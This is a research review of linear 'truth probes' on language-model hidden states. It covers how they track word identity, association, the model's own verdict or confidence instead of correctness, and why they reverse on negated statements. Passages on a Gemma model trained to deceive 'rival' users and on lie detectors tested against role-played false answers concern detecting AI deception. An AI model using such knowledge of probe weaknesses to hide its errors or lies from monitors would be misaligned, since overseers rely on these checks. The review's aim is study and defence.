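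| 5 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Answer-anchored |
| −1 | −3 | 0.27 | 0.05 | Answer-anchored |

The question matters equally in all three cases, but only the first flips. The probability in the second hardly moves because the sigmoid is nearly flat at high values, so a graph of probabilities would show one group that changes a lot and another that seems stable.

The link to accuracy could have the same cause. If blocking mostly lowers the totals, as in this example, only answers that the probe had classified as correct can flip. Most of those answers will be correct, and correct answers tend to concern well-known subjects. Question-anchored cases would then be more accurate and involve more popular subjects, even without a second mechanism.

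Luo and colleagues do not rule this out. They don't report matching the two groups by initial probability or distance from the threshold. The random-token controls show that the key tokens matter more than others, but this would also be true if there were only one mechanism. The swapping and removal experiments reuse the groups from the blocking experiment, so cases near the threshold in one experiment were near it in all three.

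An earlier step in the study seems more independent, because it did not use the sorting rule. The researchers measured how much each attention weight A affected the probe's loss L, the penalty for a wrong or hesitant prediction:

saliency = |A · ∂L/∂A|

The saliency of attention to the question had two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. For a probe of this kind, the gradient ∂L/∂A includes the factor p − z, where p is the predicted probability and z is the true label, 0 or 1. This factor is close to zero whenever the probe is confident and right. The peak near zero may therefore contain confident, correct predictions that depended heavily on the question.

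Some evidence suggests that the grouping is at least useful. Luo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each group and combined the two using a third probe's estimate of which group each case belonged to. This raised Llama-3-8B's average AUROC over the four datasets from 0.80 to 0.83, while combining two ordinary probes gave 0.81. But groups that differed only in the probe's initial confidence might produce a similar gain. A better test would take cases that started with the same value of w·h + b and check whether the changes in that value formed two clusters.

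Whether or not there are two mechanisms, many of the probe's predictions stayed the same when the question was removed. Nobody can tell whether "Columbia" is right without knowing the question, so in these cases the probe may be relying on features of the answer that tend to accompany errors. But an answer can also repeat part of the question. In the paper's example, the response says that Columbia "houses the South Carolina State House", so a probe at the end of that response can still use the link between the city and the state. This is less of a problem for a probe at "Columbia", because the state's name comes later.

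### The same answer later in a conversation

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tests whether a probe's score changes when a conversation continues. Tran fitted a linear probe to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's last-layer hidden states, averaged over the tokens of its answers to 200 TriviaQA questions. He then froze the probe's weights, sent the model a second message and used the probe to score the new answer. In that message, he asked the model to answer again, agreed with its first answer, or called that answer wrong and supplied either the right answer or a plausible wrong one.

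If the probe measured correctness, its score would rise when the model switched to the right answer, fall when it abandoned the right answer, and otherwise stay about the same. The score rose by 0.64 on average when the model corrected its answer after being given the right one, and fell by 0.35 when the model was persuaded to replace a right answer with a wrong one. But it also rose by 0.38 when Tran asked again and the model stayed wrong. In 67 of these 81 cases, the model repeated its answer exactly, and the score rose by 0.40. Neither the question nor the answer had changed in those 67 cases, so the probe must have responded to something else in the conversation.

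Tran concludes that on this model the probe follows the answer the model keeps more than it follows the truth. The fact that text repeating an earlier answer is easier to predict doesn't seem to explain the rise in the probe's score. Among the answers that stayed wrong, the change in that score was only weakly related to the change in the answer's probability.

The rise makes wrong answers look better, so errors are harder to detect. After messages that argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC on held-out questions fell from 0.85 to 0.65. P(True) stayed at about 0.85, so the model could still recognise many of its errors when asked about them directly.

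Most of the evidence that other models behave this way came from probes scored on their own training questions. Such a probe separates right and wrong answers almost perfectly, so wrong answers start with scores near 0 that can hardly do anything but rise. Tran therefore repeated the test on questions the probe had not seen. After the question was asked again, the score still rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B, and by 0.20 for Llama-3-8B once he had removed text that the model had repeated by mistake. It rose by 0.07 for Qwen2-7B, but the margin of error included zero. For Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell.

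## What the signal may track other than correctness

A probe that ranks two answers to the same question may be tracking something other than correctness, because training picks up any feature that separates the right examples from the wrong ones. If right answers also tend to be familiar words, or answers that the model would stand by when asked, researchers can't tell from the labels which feature the probe has learned. They can find out only by testing it on cases where correctness and the other feature don't coincide, such as right answers that are unfamiliar words.

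*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to show how misleading a probe can be when the truth coincides with the answer the model should give. The prompt gives the model a secret digit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the digit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true digit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu trained such a probe on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to deceive rivals every time. In conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006 for the true digit, and therefore 0.994 for the answer the model should give.

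A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, identified the true digit with an AUROC of 1, so the information was still in the hidden states even though the first probe's result suggested otherwise. The second probe may only be detecting a copy of the digit from the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models represent facts. But it does show that an ambiguity in the training labels can produce a score near 0.

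### The word itself

The hidden state at "Hartford" encodes which word it is, so a probe at that position can learn which words are usually right. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) describe an extreme case in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the catalogue numbers of software weaknesses and attack techniques, and counted a response as wrong if it contained a number that did not exist. A classifier given the numbers but no hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.98. Some numbers appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifier could partly memorise a list. A high probe score on this task would therefore not be evidence that the model had evaluated its answer.

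Word identity can also dominate the signal when the answers are ordinary words. For example, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together at the last word whether or not they were true, which is why Marks and Tegmark preferred to read the signal at the full stop.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measures the effect of ending a sentence with a full stop. Vicidomini used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and read the hidden state at the last token. With a full stop, the last token is the same in both sentences, so at layer 0, before attention has brought in information from other words, the two states are identical and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the last token is the word that differs, and the AUROC at layer 0 averaged 0.534 over six models. The excess over 0.5 can come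 only from the words themselves, perhaps because the true endings were more common words.

The full stop also affected Vicidomini's comparison of an ordinary linear probe with a single direction, the one along which the two sentences of a pair differ most. The probe's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.094 with the full stop, but by only 0.016 without it. Vicidomini concludes that the single direction nearly matches the probe without the full stop because it picks up the word's identity. This explanation seems incomplete, since identity alone gave an AUROC of only 0.534. The truth signal might also be easier to capture with one direction at the word itself.

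The signal is usually strongest at the answer, but there it is mixed with information about which word the answer is. Reading the signal at a full stop just after the answer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because attention can carry forward the word's identity as well as its correctness. Reading there also works only if the model has carried the truth signal that far.

In free text, different tokens can follow an answer. An unsure model might continue with "or", and a probe could learn that this word often follows wrong answers. The choice of punctuation mark seems to matter much less. In a control experiment, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) replaced the colon at the end of a prompt with a full stop, and the truth direction barely changed, especially in the later layers.

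The results of Orgad and colleagues fit this trade-off only loosely. On Winobias, their probe did slightly better at the answer than at the next token, which may be partly because it learned which professions were usually right. But the advantage was just as large on Winogrande, where the nouns vary more. On factual questions, answers vary so widely that learning which words are usually correct would help little, so word identity is unlikely to explain most of the signal.

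Jayabahu's game includes a better control for tasks with fixed options. In each conversation, the prompt randomly assigns two letters to the digits, and the model answers with a letter. The digit can't be inferred from the letter alone, so a probe cannot succeed by learning that one letter is usually right.

### Recall

A model can answer wrongly because it has no relevant knowledge and guesses, or because it recalls something that does not answer the question. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something. If so, a probe trained on those states should detect wrong guesses but miss errors that come from recall.

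They illustrate the second kind of error with Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". A model that has learned this association may use it to answer correctly that Obama taught law in Chicago, but also to answer wrongly that he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. For an obscure person such as "Brenda Johnston", the model may have no association to use and produce a plausible city.

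The experiment itself used questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Cheang and colleagues put 12,293 of these to Llama-3-8B, then blocked attention from later tokens to the person's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

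The sums run over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero if blocking the name does not change the prediction, and it grows as the two predictions differ more. The researchers used the average divergence for correct answers as a threshold. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the threshold, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

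They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3-8B.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last prompt token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden states at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last prompt token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
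| Page views of the person's Wikipedia article | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every detector works well on unassociated errors, including the one that uses only the person's popularity. On associated errors, the detectors that use no internal information do no better than guessing, and the best probe reaches 0.69. Mistral-7B-v0.3 shows the same pattern, with scores at the last prompt token of 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated errors.

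A single score for all errors can hide this failure. Because AUROC compares pairs of answers, one probe's score on a mixture is the average of its scores on the two kinds of error, weighted by how common they are. Suppose a probe scores 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones. With the numbers of errors that Llama-3-8B made, the combined AUROC is

(7,381 × 0.90 + 1,406 × 0.60) / 8,787 ≈ 0.85

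A reader who saw only the 0.85 would have no reason to suspect that the probe was nearly useless on one error in six.

The mix of error types also depends on the questions. About 1 per cent of Llama's errors about the least popular people were associated, compared with about 29 per cent for the most popular. The same imaginary probe would score 0.90 on the first group and 0.81 on the second, with no change in its accuracy on each type of error. Because people probably ask more often about well-known subjects, associated errors are likely to matter more in practice than one would expect from their overall number.

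The sorting rule makes some of this result inevitable. It classes wrong answers as associated errors when they depend on the person's name as much as a typical correct answer does, so any probe that relies on this dependence must do worse on them. But the researchers also trained a separate detector only on associated errors and correct answers. If the hidden states had contained a strong, separate signal of truth, that detector could have used it.

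In a further experiment, Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse when its answer would be an unassociated error and to keep its correct answers. On new questions, it refused in 82 per cent of cases where it would have made an unassociated error, 28 per cent where it would have made an associated one, and 29.5 per cent where it would have been right. The training did not selectively prevent associated errors, since the model refused on those questions about as often as on ones it could answer.

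The hidden-state detectors read the model's states before it answered, so they could only forecast an error. Cheang and colleagues did not test the exact answer tokens. Orgad and colleagues' experiment with 30 sampled answers gives some reason to expect better results at those tokens, because their probe often picked the right answer even when the model mostly repeated the same wrong answer. Many of those repeated mistakes may have been associated errors, though nobody classified them that way. The score of 0.69 suggests that, even before the answer, the hidden states contain a little more information about correctness than popularity and output probability do.

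### The model's own verdict

The signal at the answer might instead track the model's own assessment of what it has written. On most data, this is hard to distinguish from correctness because the two tend to match. Lu therefore collected cases in which they differ.

Four instruct models answered each question eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, chose one of each, and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Only confident verdicts counted, with a probability of "Yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. This gives four groups:

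| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

Groups B and C distinguish a probe for correctness, which should score B higher, from a probe for the model's verdict, which should score C higher.

Lu first made an ordinary truth direction by subtracting the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of right ones, using the final token of each answer. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, so question difficulty cancels out. Lu made one direction from mathematics problems and another from questions about film actors, and tested each on the other subject. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction tended to score C above B, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.87. Although it was made only from correctness labels, the direction tended to follow the model's verdict when the verdict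 and the label disagreed.

The algebra shows how this can happen. Let a, b, c and d be the average hidden states of the four groups. The effects of the verdict and of correctness are

J = ½[(a − b) + (c − d)]

T = ½[(a − c) + (b − d)]

When correctness and verdict usually agree, most training examples come from A and D, and a probe learns roughly the direction a − d, which equals T + J. The difference between the two conflicting groups, c − b, equals J − T. The average score of C minus that of B along this direction is therefore

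(T + J)·(J − T) = |J|² − |T|²

When the model's verdict conflicts with correctness, the probe ranks answers by whichever has the larger effect on the hidden state. If the verdict shifts the hidden state by three units and correctness shifts it by one, wrong answers that the model endorses score 3² − 1² = 8 higher than correct answers that it rejects, even though the hidden states contain some information about correctness.

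Lu then tested J and T as separate directions. The table gives the AUROC on groups B and C, with J scored on the verdict and T on correctness.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | J, for the verdict | T, for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Films | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films | Mathematics | 0.57 | 0.43 |
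| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics | Films | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films | Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The verdict direction works every time, but the correctness direction always scores below chance. Moving to a new subject is not the main cause, because T also scored below 0.5 in seven of eight tests on new questions from the same subject. The probability and length of the response don't explain the pattern either, since it remained when Lu adjusted for both.

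The hidden states may still contain information about correctness despite these low scores. In the training data, B's average score minus C's along T is |T|² − T·J. This is negative when T and J point in similar directions and J is larger, so a reversed score is a sign that the two effects overlap. If u is the part of T at right angles to J, the same difference along u is |u|², which is positive unless u is zero. The reversal along T alone therefore does not rule out a direction that scores B above C, although u might not work on new questions. Lu also notes that the experiments do not test non-linear probes or probes adapted to a particular task.

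The conflicting cases include only those where the model's verdict is wrong, so a probe that follows the verdict must fail on them. Lu does not estimate how common these cases are in ordinary use. The same probe could detect errors well on the rest of the model's answers.

Other results suggest that the signal overlaps with the verdict the model would give, but that some of what a probe picks up does not appear in that verdict. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, a probe ranked the answers to a question better than P(True) did, even though P(True) is itself a measure of the model's verdict. When Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B a question again, the probe's score rose for answers that stayed wrong, while P(True) barely moved.

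### Output confidence

If a probe measured only the model's confidence in its words, the output probabilities would predict correctness just as well. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared the two in seven models of different sizes, using 500 TriviaQA questions. They trained probes just before the response and at its first four tokens, and kept the best one. They calculated the confidence score from the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, adjusted for length.

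| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence does better than the probes in all but the two smallest models, by up to 0.10. (The paper's abstract puts the largest gap at 0.157, which does not match these figures.) But the probes did not necessarily read the exact answer, and each had only about 400 training examples, while Orgad and colleagues usually had 10,000. Even without these handicaps, Orgad and colleagues' probes only matched a simple confidence score for base models on TriviaQA, and six of the seven models in the table are base models.

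The overlap is unsurprising, since the model computes its output probabilities from its hidden states. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that entropy is most informative at the first token, as Snel and Oh found for unsupported text. First-token entropy separates right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as entropy averaged over the whole answer. A probe that reads the hidden state just before the answer has access to the same information.

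Comparing two separate scores does not show whether the probe knows anything that confidence misses. Li and colleagues measured this directly by adding hidden states to a detector that already used everything else:

gain = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

H stands for the hidden states at the answer. S combines the output probabilities, the agreement between repeated answers, the text and form of the answer, and the prompt. On the catalogue numbers, adding H to S raised the detector's score by only 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B, but the score was already close to perfect and had little room to improve. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. When the researchers also gave the detector Llama's full response, the gain from H fell to 0.039, with a margin of error that excluded zero.

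Hidden states therefore contain some information about errors that confidence and wording do not, but much less than a probe's score alone would suggest. The same comparison matters when a probe is applied to another task, because confidence scores need no training and can also work there. The remaining gain may reflect recall or the model's verdict rather than truth.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for signs of error that do not depend on confidence. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. They compared Llama-3.1-8B's most confident right answers to multiple-choice questions with its most confident wrong answers, and then with uncertain right answers. They found 700 features that were more active only when the model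 was uncertain, 255 only when it was wrong, and 102 in both cases.

The error features were much weaker. Some uncertainty features differed between the groups by more than six standard deviations, but no error feature differed by as much as 0.8. The error category was also unstable. When the researchers divided the answers at the median confidence instead of comparing the extremes, only 7.5 per cent of the error features stayed in that category, and most of the others also reflected uncertainty.

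To see whether the model used these features, Patel and colleagues set them to zero one at a time. Removing one uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points. Of the 137 error features they tested, 68 per cent had almost no effect on accuracy. These features may result from whatever caused the error, or the model may use them only in other situations, such as when it is asked to check its answer.

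Roy and colleagues also tested their probes' directions by changing the model's state at the position just before the response. They added the difference between the average states for wrong and right answers, scaled by factors from −3 to 3, and let the model continue. This corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the seven models.

The failure is weaker evidence against a truth signal than it seems. Adding the same vector for every question cannot supply a missing fact, such as that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut. At most, it could make the model favour answers it already rates as more likely to be true, and at this position the model has not yet written an answer to evaluate. Marks and Tegmark shifted the states at the end of a finished statement and changed whether the model classified it as true, which did not require the model to find a missing fact. A correction rate of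 exactly zero is also odd, because disturbing a model should turn a few wrong answers into right ones by chance. Roy and colleagues do not report how often the answers changed at all.

### Plausible and familiar wording

True sentences are often more probable than false ones, so a probe trained on statements might measure only how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark tested this with 10,000 texts that made no factual claim and ended in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. If truth directions measured probability, a probe trained to tell these endings apart should also separate true statements from false ones.

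The plausibility probe distinguished true statements from false ones only where truth and probability went together. For statements about the meaning of Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the log probability that Llama-2-70B gave the text was 0.95, and the probe was accurate. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.89. The model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in", for example, although that makes the sentence false. The probe did worse than chance where truth and probability were opposed in this way. Training a truth probe on statements together with their negations helps to prevent the same mistake, because probability then correlates positively with truth in one half of the data and negatively in the other.

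A model might also recognise a true statement only when its wording resembles sentences from its training data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by rewording statements while trying to preserve their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to imitate the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the wording was.

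Each version of the statements had its own newly trained probe, so no probe was tested on wording it had never seen. True and false statements went through the same changes, so unfamiliar wording alone could not distinguish them. A lower score therefore means that the hidden states separated true from false less clearly.

On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. The same happened on three sets of question–answer pairs. The decline varied widely between models, from almost none in Gemma-3 4B to the steepest in Llama-3.1 70B, the largest model.

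Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training data. But typos can also make a statement hard to understand. If a typo turns a city's name into an unrecognisable string, the model cannot determine whether the statement is true, and even a perfect truth signal would weaken. The model's explicit judgements should then get worse too, and they did. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, P(True) declined faster than either kind of probe, so the internal signal was no more fragile than the model's explicit judgements.

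The researchers also repeated the test with questions that the model had answered correctly, and the decline was about as steep. But the model had answered those questions in their original wording, so it may have answered the reworded versions incorrectly. A stronger test would check whether the probe's score falls on reworded questions that the model still gets right.

Translation did not fit the general pattern. It made the probes much worse without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar wording, at least as measured by perplexity, cannot be the whole explanation. Errors by the translation program or the model's weaker knowledge in other languages might have contributed.

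Earlier probes failed when researchers trained them on ordinary statements and tested them on statements containing "not". But a non-linear probe trained on negated statements scored as well as one trained on the originals, so the hidden states still separated true from false. The earlier probes failed because the direction they had learned did not work for negated statements.

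## The case for a single truth direction

According to the single-direction hypothesis, the same vector w separates true statements from false ones whatever their topic and sentence form. A probe that fails on negated statements may have learned the wrong direction, in which case better training data should produce a probe that works. Alternatively, no single direction may work for every kind of statement. This matters in practice because people want to use truth probes on statements they can't check themselves, which will often differ from the training data.

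Marks and Tegmark made the first detailed case for the hypothesis in 2023, with models from the Llama and Llama 2 families.

### Transfer between unrelated topics

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements so simple and uncontroversial that confusing data could not explain a probe's failure. They wrote 1,496 that place a city in a country, 354 that translate a Spanish word, and 1,980 that compare numbers, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". They made further sets by negating the statements, replacing "larger" with "smaller", or joining two statements with "and" or "or". The two halves of an "and" statement were true independently, each with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so the whole statement was true half the time.

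Marks and Tegmark then trained probes on some sets and tested them on others. With all three training methods they tried, probes trained on both "larger" and "smaller" number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95 per cent accuracy in the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The two topics share almost no vocabulary, so these probes can't have succeeded by learning which words tend to be right. Transfer was weaker in the 7-billion version, and they suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts.

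A model might also represent something in between. A comment on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise* suggests "accurate factual recall" as an example. A direction for that would transfer from cities to translations but not to number comparisons, which don't require recalling facts.

The truth directions for different sets of statements did not always match. In the first Llama model with 13 billion parameters, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was at right angles to the direction for their negations. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were nearly opposite. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model represents truth alongside other features that sometimes correlate with it. For example, if the hidden state encodes whether the first number is larger, that feature indicates a true statement in the "larger than" set and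 a false one in the "smaller than" set. Training on both sets should cancel the feature and leave truth, and it did improve transfer.

### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether Llama 2 uses the direction, since accurate transfer doesn't establish that it does. They gave the model a prompt with two labelled translations followed by a new one, and asked it to label the new one "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added the direction to the hidden states at the end of the new statement, which they had found to be influential in a patching experiment. They scaled the direction so that adding it turned an average false statement into an average true one, as measured by the probe.

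Let D be the model's average value of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). They measured the effect on false statements as

effect = (D(false, shifted) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and 1 means it made the model label false statements true as confidently as true ones. If D is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, an effect of 0.85 means the shift raised D for false statements to 0.42. For true statements, they subtracted the direction and measured how far D fell toward its normal value for false ones.

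The table gives the effects for directions found by subtracting one class's average hidden state from the other's. All the tests used Spanish translations.

| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
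| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities and their negations almost completely reversed the 13-billion-parameter model's true-or-false answers about translations. Logistic regression on the same statements found a direction that classified the translations about as well but had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to logistic regression being fitted to best separate the classes. If another feature overlaps with truth, the fitted direction tilts away from that feature, so it still classifies well but is no longer the direction that the model uses.

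The last row weakens the evidence, because a direction for plausibility, learned from texts that made no factual claim, moved the 13-billion-parameter model 70 per cent of the way from "FALSE" to "TRUE". True statements in the Spanish translation set also tend to be more probable, so a shift towards "plausible" might look like a shift towards "true". Negated translations, where true statements tend to be less probable, would have been a better test. The results for "larger than and smaller than" are also puzzling, because adding the "smaller than" statements improved the probe's accuracy on translations but sharply reduced its effect on the 13-billion-parameter model.

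Successfully intervening on one direction also doesn't show that it is the only one that works. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) found sets of several directions, each of which could flip a model's responses to factual statements.

### Why probes reverse on "not"

A few months before the first version of Marks and Tegmark's paper, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a truth probe could fail badly. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a 33-billion-parameter Llama model, trained it on plain statements, and tested it on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They did this at three layers and kept the best of ten probes each time.

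Accuracy was 0.81–0.83 on plain scientific facts but 0.37–0.41 on negated ones, clearly worse than guessing. Negation also lowered accuracy on statements about companies, from 0.72–0.77 to 0.43–0.56.

Marks and Tegmark's idea of "close association" offers an explanation. Paris and France often occur together in text, and they do so in "Paris is not in France" as much as in "Paris is in France". Suppose that a probe gives a score of 1 when the city and country are associated, and 0 when they aren't:

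| Statement | True? | Associated? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | 0 |

The probe scores the true statement higher than the false one when both are plain, giving an AUROC of 1, and lower when both are negated, giving an AUROC of 0. The scores on negated statements carry as much information as those on plain ones, because replacing w with −w would make the probe perfect on negated statements, though it would then fail on plain ones. Testing all four statements together would give an AUROC of 0.5, so a researcher who mixed the two forms could easily conclude there was no signal.

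Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a signal to the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong about whether a stock will rise. A forecaster can do very well by reversing his predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe the reversed forecasts. Similarly, a probe's output can be accurate without corresponding to anything the model treats as true.

They also trained new probes on all the plain statements, including the scientific facts, plus 550 labelled negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated scientific facts rose only to between 0.53 and 0.60. One possible reason is that these probes had seen the scientific facts only in plain form, so a neural network could learn to follow association for those facts and reverse it for companies.

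The method of Burns and colleagues, which needs no labels, did no better. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement and its negation, with the penalty

L = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the probe's output for the plain statement and p⁻ its output for the negation. The first term requires the two outputs to add up to 1, and the second requires one of them to be near 0. A probe can satisfy both by giving every plain statement 1 and every negated statement 0. At the last layer, Levinstein and Herrmann's probe averaged 0.97 on plain statements and 0.04 on negated ones, and was right 55 per cent of the time. It had learned to detect the word "not", even though they had adjusted the hidden states in a way meant to hide it.

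Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth, and argued that more varied training data would only partly help. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear to them, and most of those are also commonly believed and easy to verify. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" statements would pass every test on such data. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot rule this out with the statements in their own datasets.

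### Truth and polarity

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, gave a geometric account of the failure. They proposed that a statement's truth affects the hidden state along two directions. One, t_G, is the general truth direction. The effect of the other, t_P, depends on the statement's polarity, meaning whether it is plain or negated. In a simplified form,

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

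where μ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. From false to true, the hidden state of a plain statement therefore moves along t_G + t_P, while that of a negated one moves along t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on plain statements learns roughly the first of these. On negated statements, its average score for true minus its average score for false is proportional to

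(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The same algebra applies when a model's verdict conflicts with correctness. If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe's predictions reverse. If they are equally long, the directions for plain and negated statements are at right angles, as Marks and Tegmark found for statements about cities, and the probe does no better than chance. If t_G is longer, the probe transfers.

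Adding the directions learned from the two kinds of statement recovers t_G, and subtracting them recovers t_P, a construction that Vicidomini later used. Splitting the directions into these two components also explains why training on statements and their negations helps.

The product τ·p is 1 for true plain statements and false negated ones, which are exactly the statements that pair Paris with France. So although the formula describes the geometry, t_P could just as well be a direction for association on this kind of data.

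Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A reader of an Alignment Forum summary of *Truth is Universal* asked whether t_G might itself be a mixture that would fail on, say, French text. Bürger replied that nobody could rule this out without testing every possible change. But t_G had worked on new topics, new types of statement and sentences that ended in an exclamation mark. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* describes a different kind of second dimension, because its directions for "is true" and "is false" are not exact opposites.

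According to the summary of *Truth is Universal*, the classifier that Bürger and colleagues built from these directions was 94 per cent accurate on simple statements and 95 per cent accurate on lies that models told in realistic scenarios. Logistic regression reached 79 per cent on the lies. However, there were only 52 scenarios. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-wrote, tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when the right and wrong answers came from the same character, so a probe that does well only when the prompts differ may be detecting the prompt rather than the correctness of the answer.

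### How the direction changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

At layer 4, a probe trained on plain statements about cities already classified other plain statements almost perfectly, but its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. Probes trained the same way on later layers did no better on negated statements until layer 10. In the middle layers, they began to work on both plain and negated statements.

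The lengths of the two directions changed at the same time. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 per cent, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P, which was shrinking. This fits the formula above, which predicts a reversed score when t_P is longer and a correct one when t_G is longer. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar rotation in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for cities and their negations started out opposite, became perpendicular and then aligned. They suggested that the model first computes something like association, and later a more abstract feature closer to truth.

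Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's computation, not a universal property of truth directions. This criticism does not rule out the general direction, because that is the part that grows. The single-direction hypothesis also holds for short statements of fact, but only in the middle and later layers. A researcher who probes an earlier layer will find a probe that appears to detect truth very well but tracks something else, and testing it on more plain statements will not reveal the mistake.

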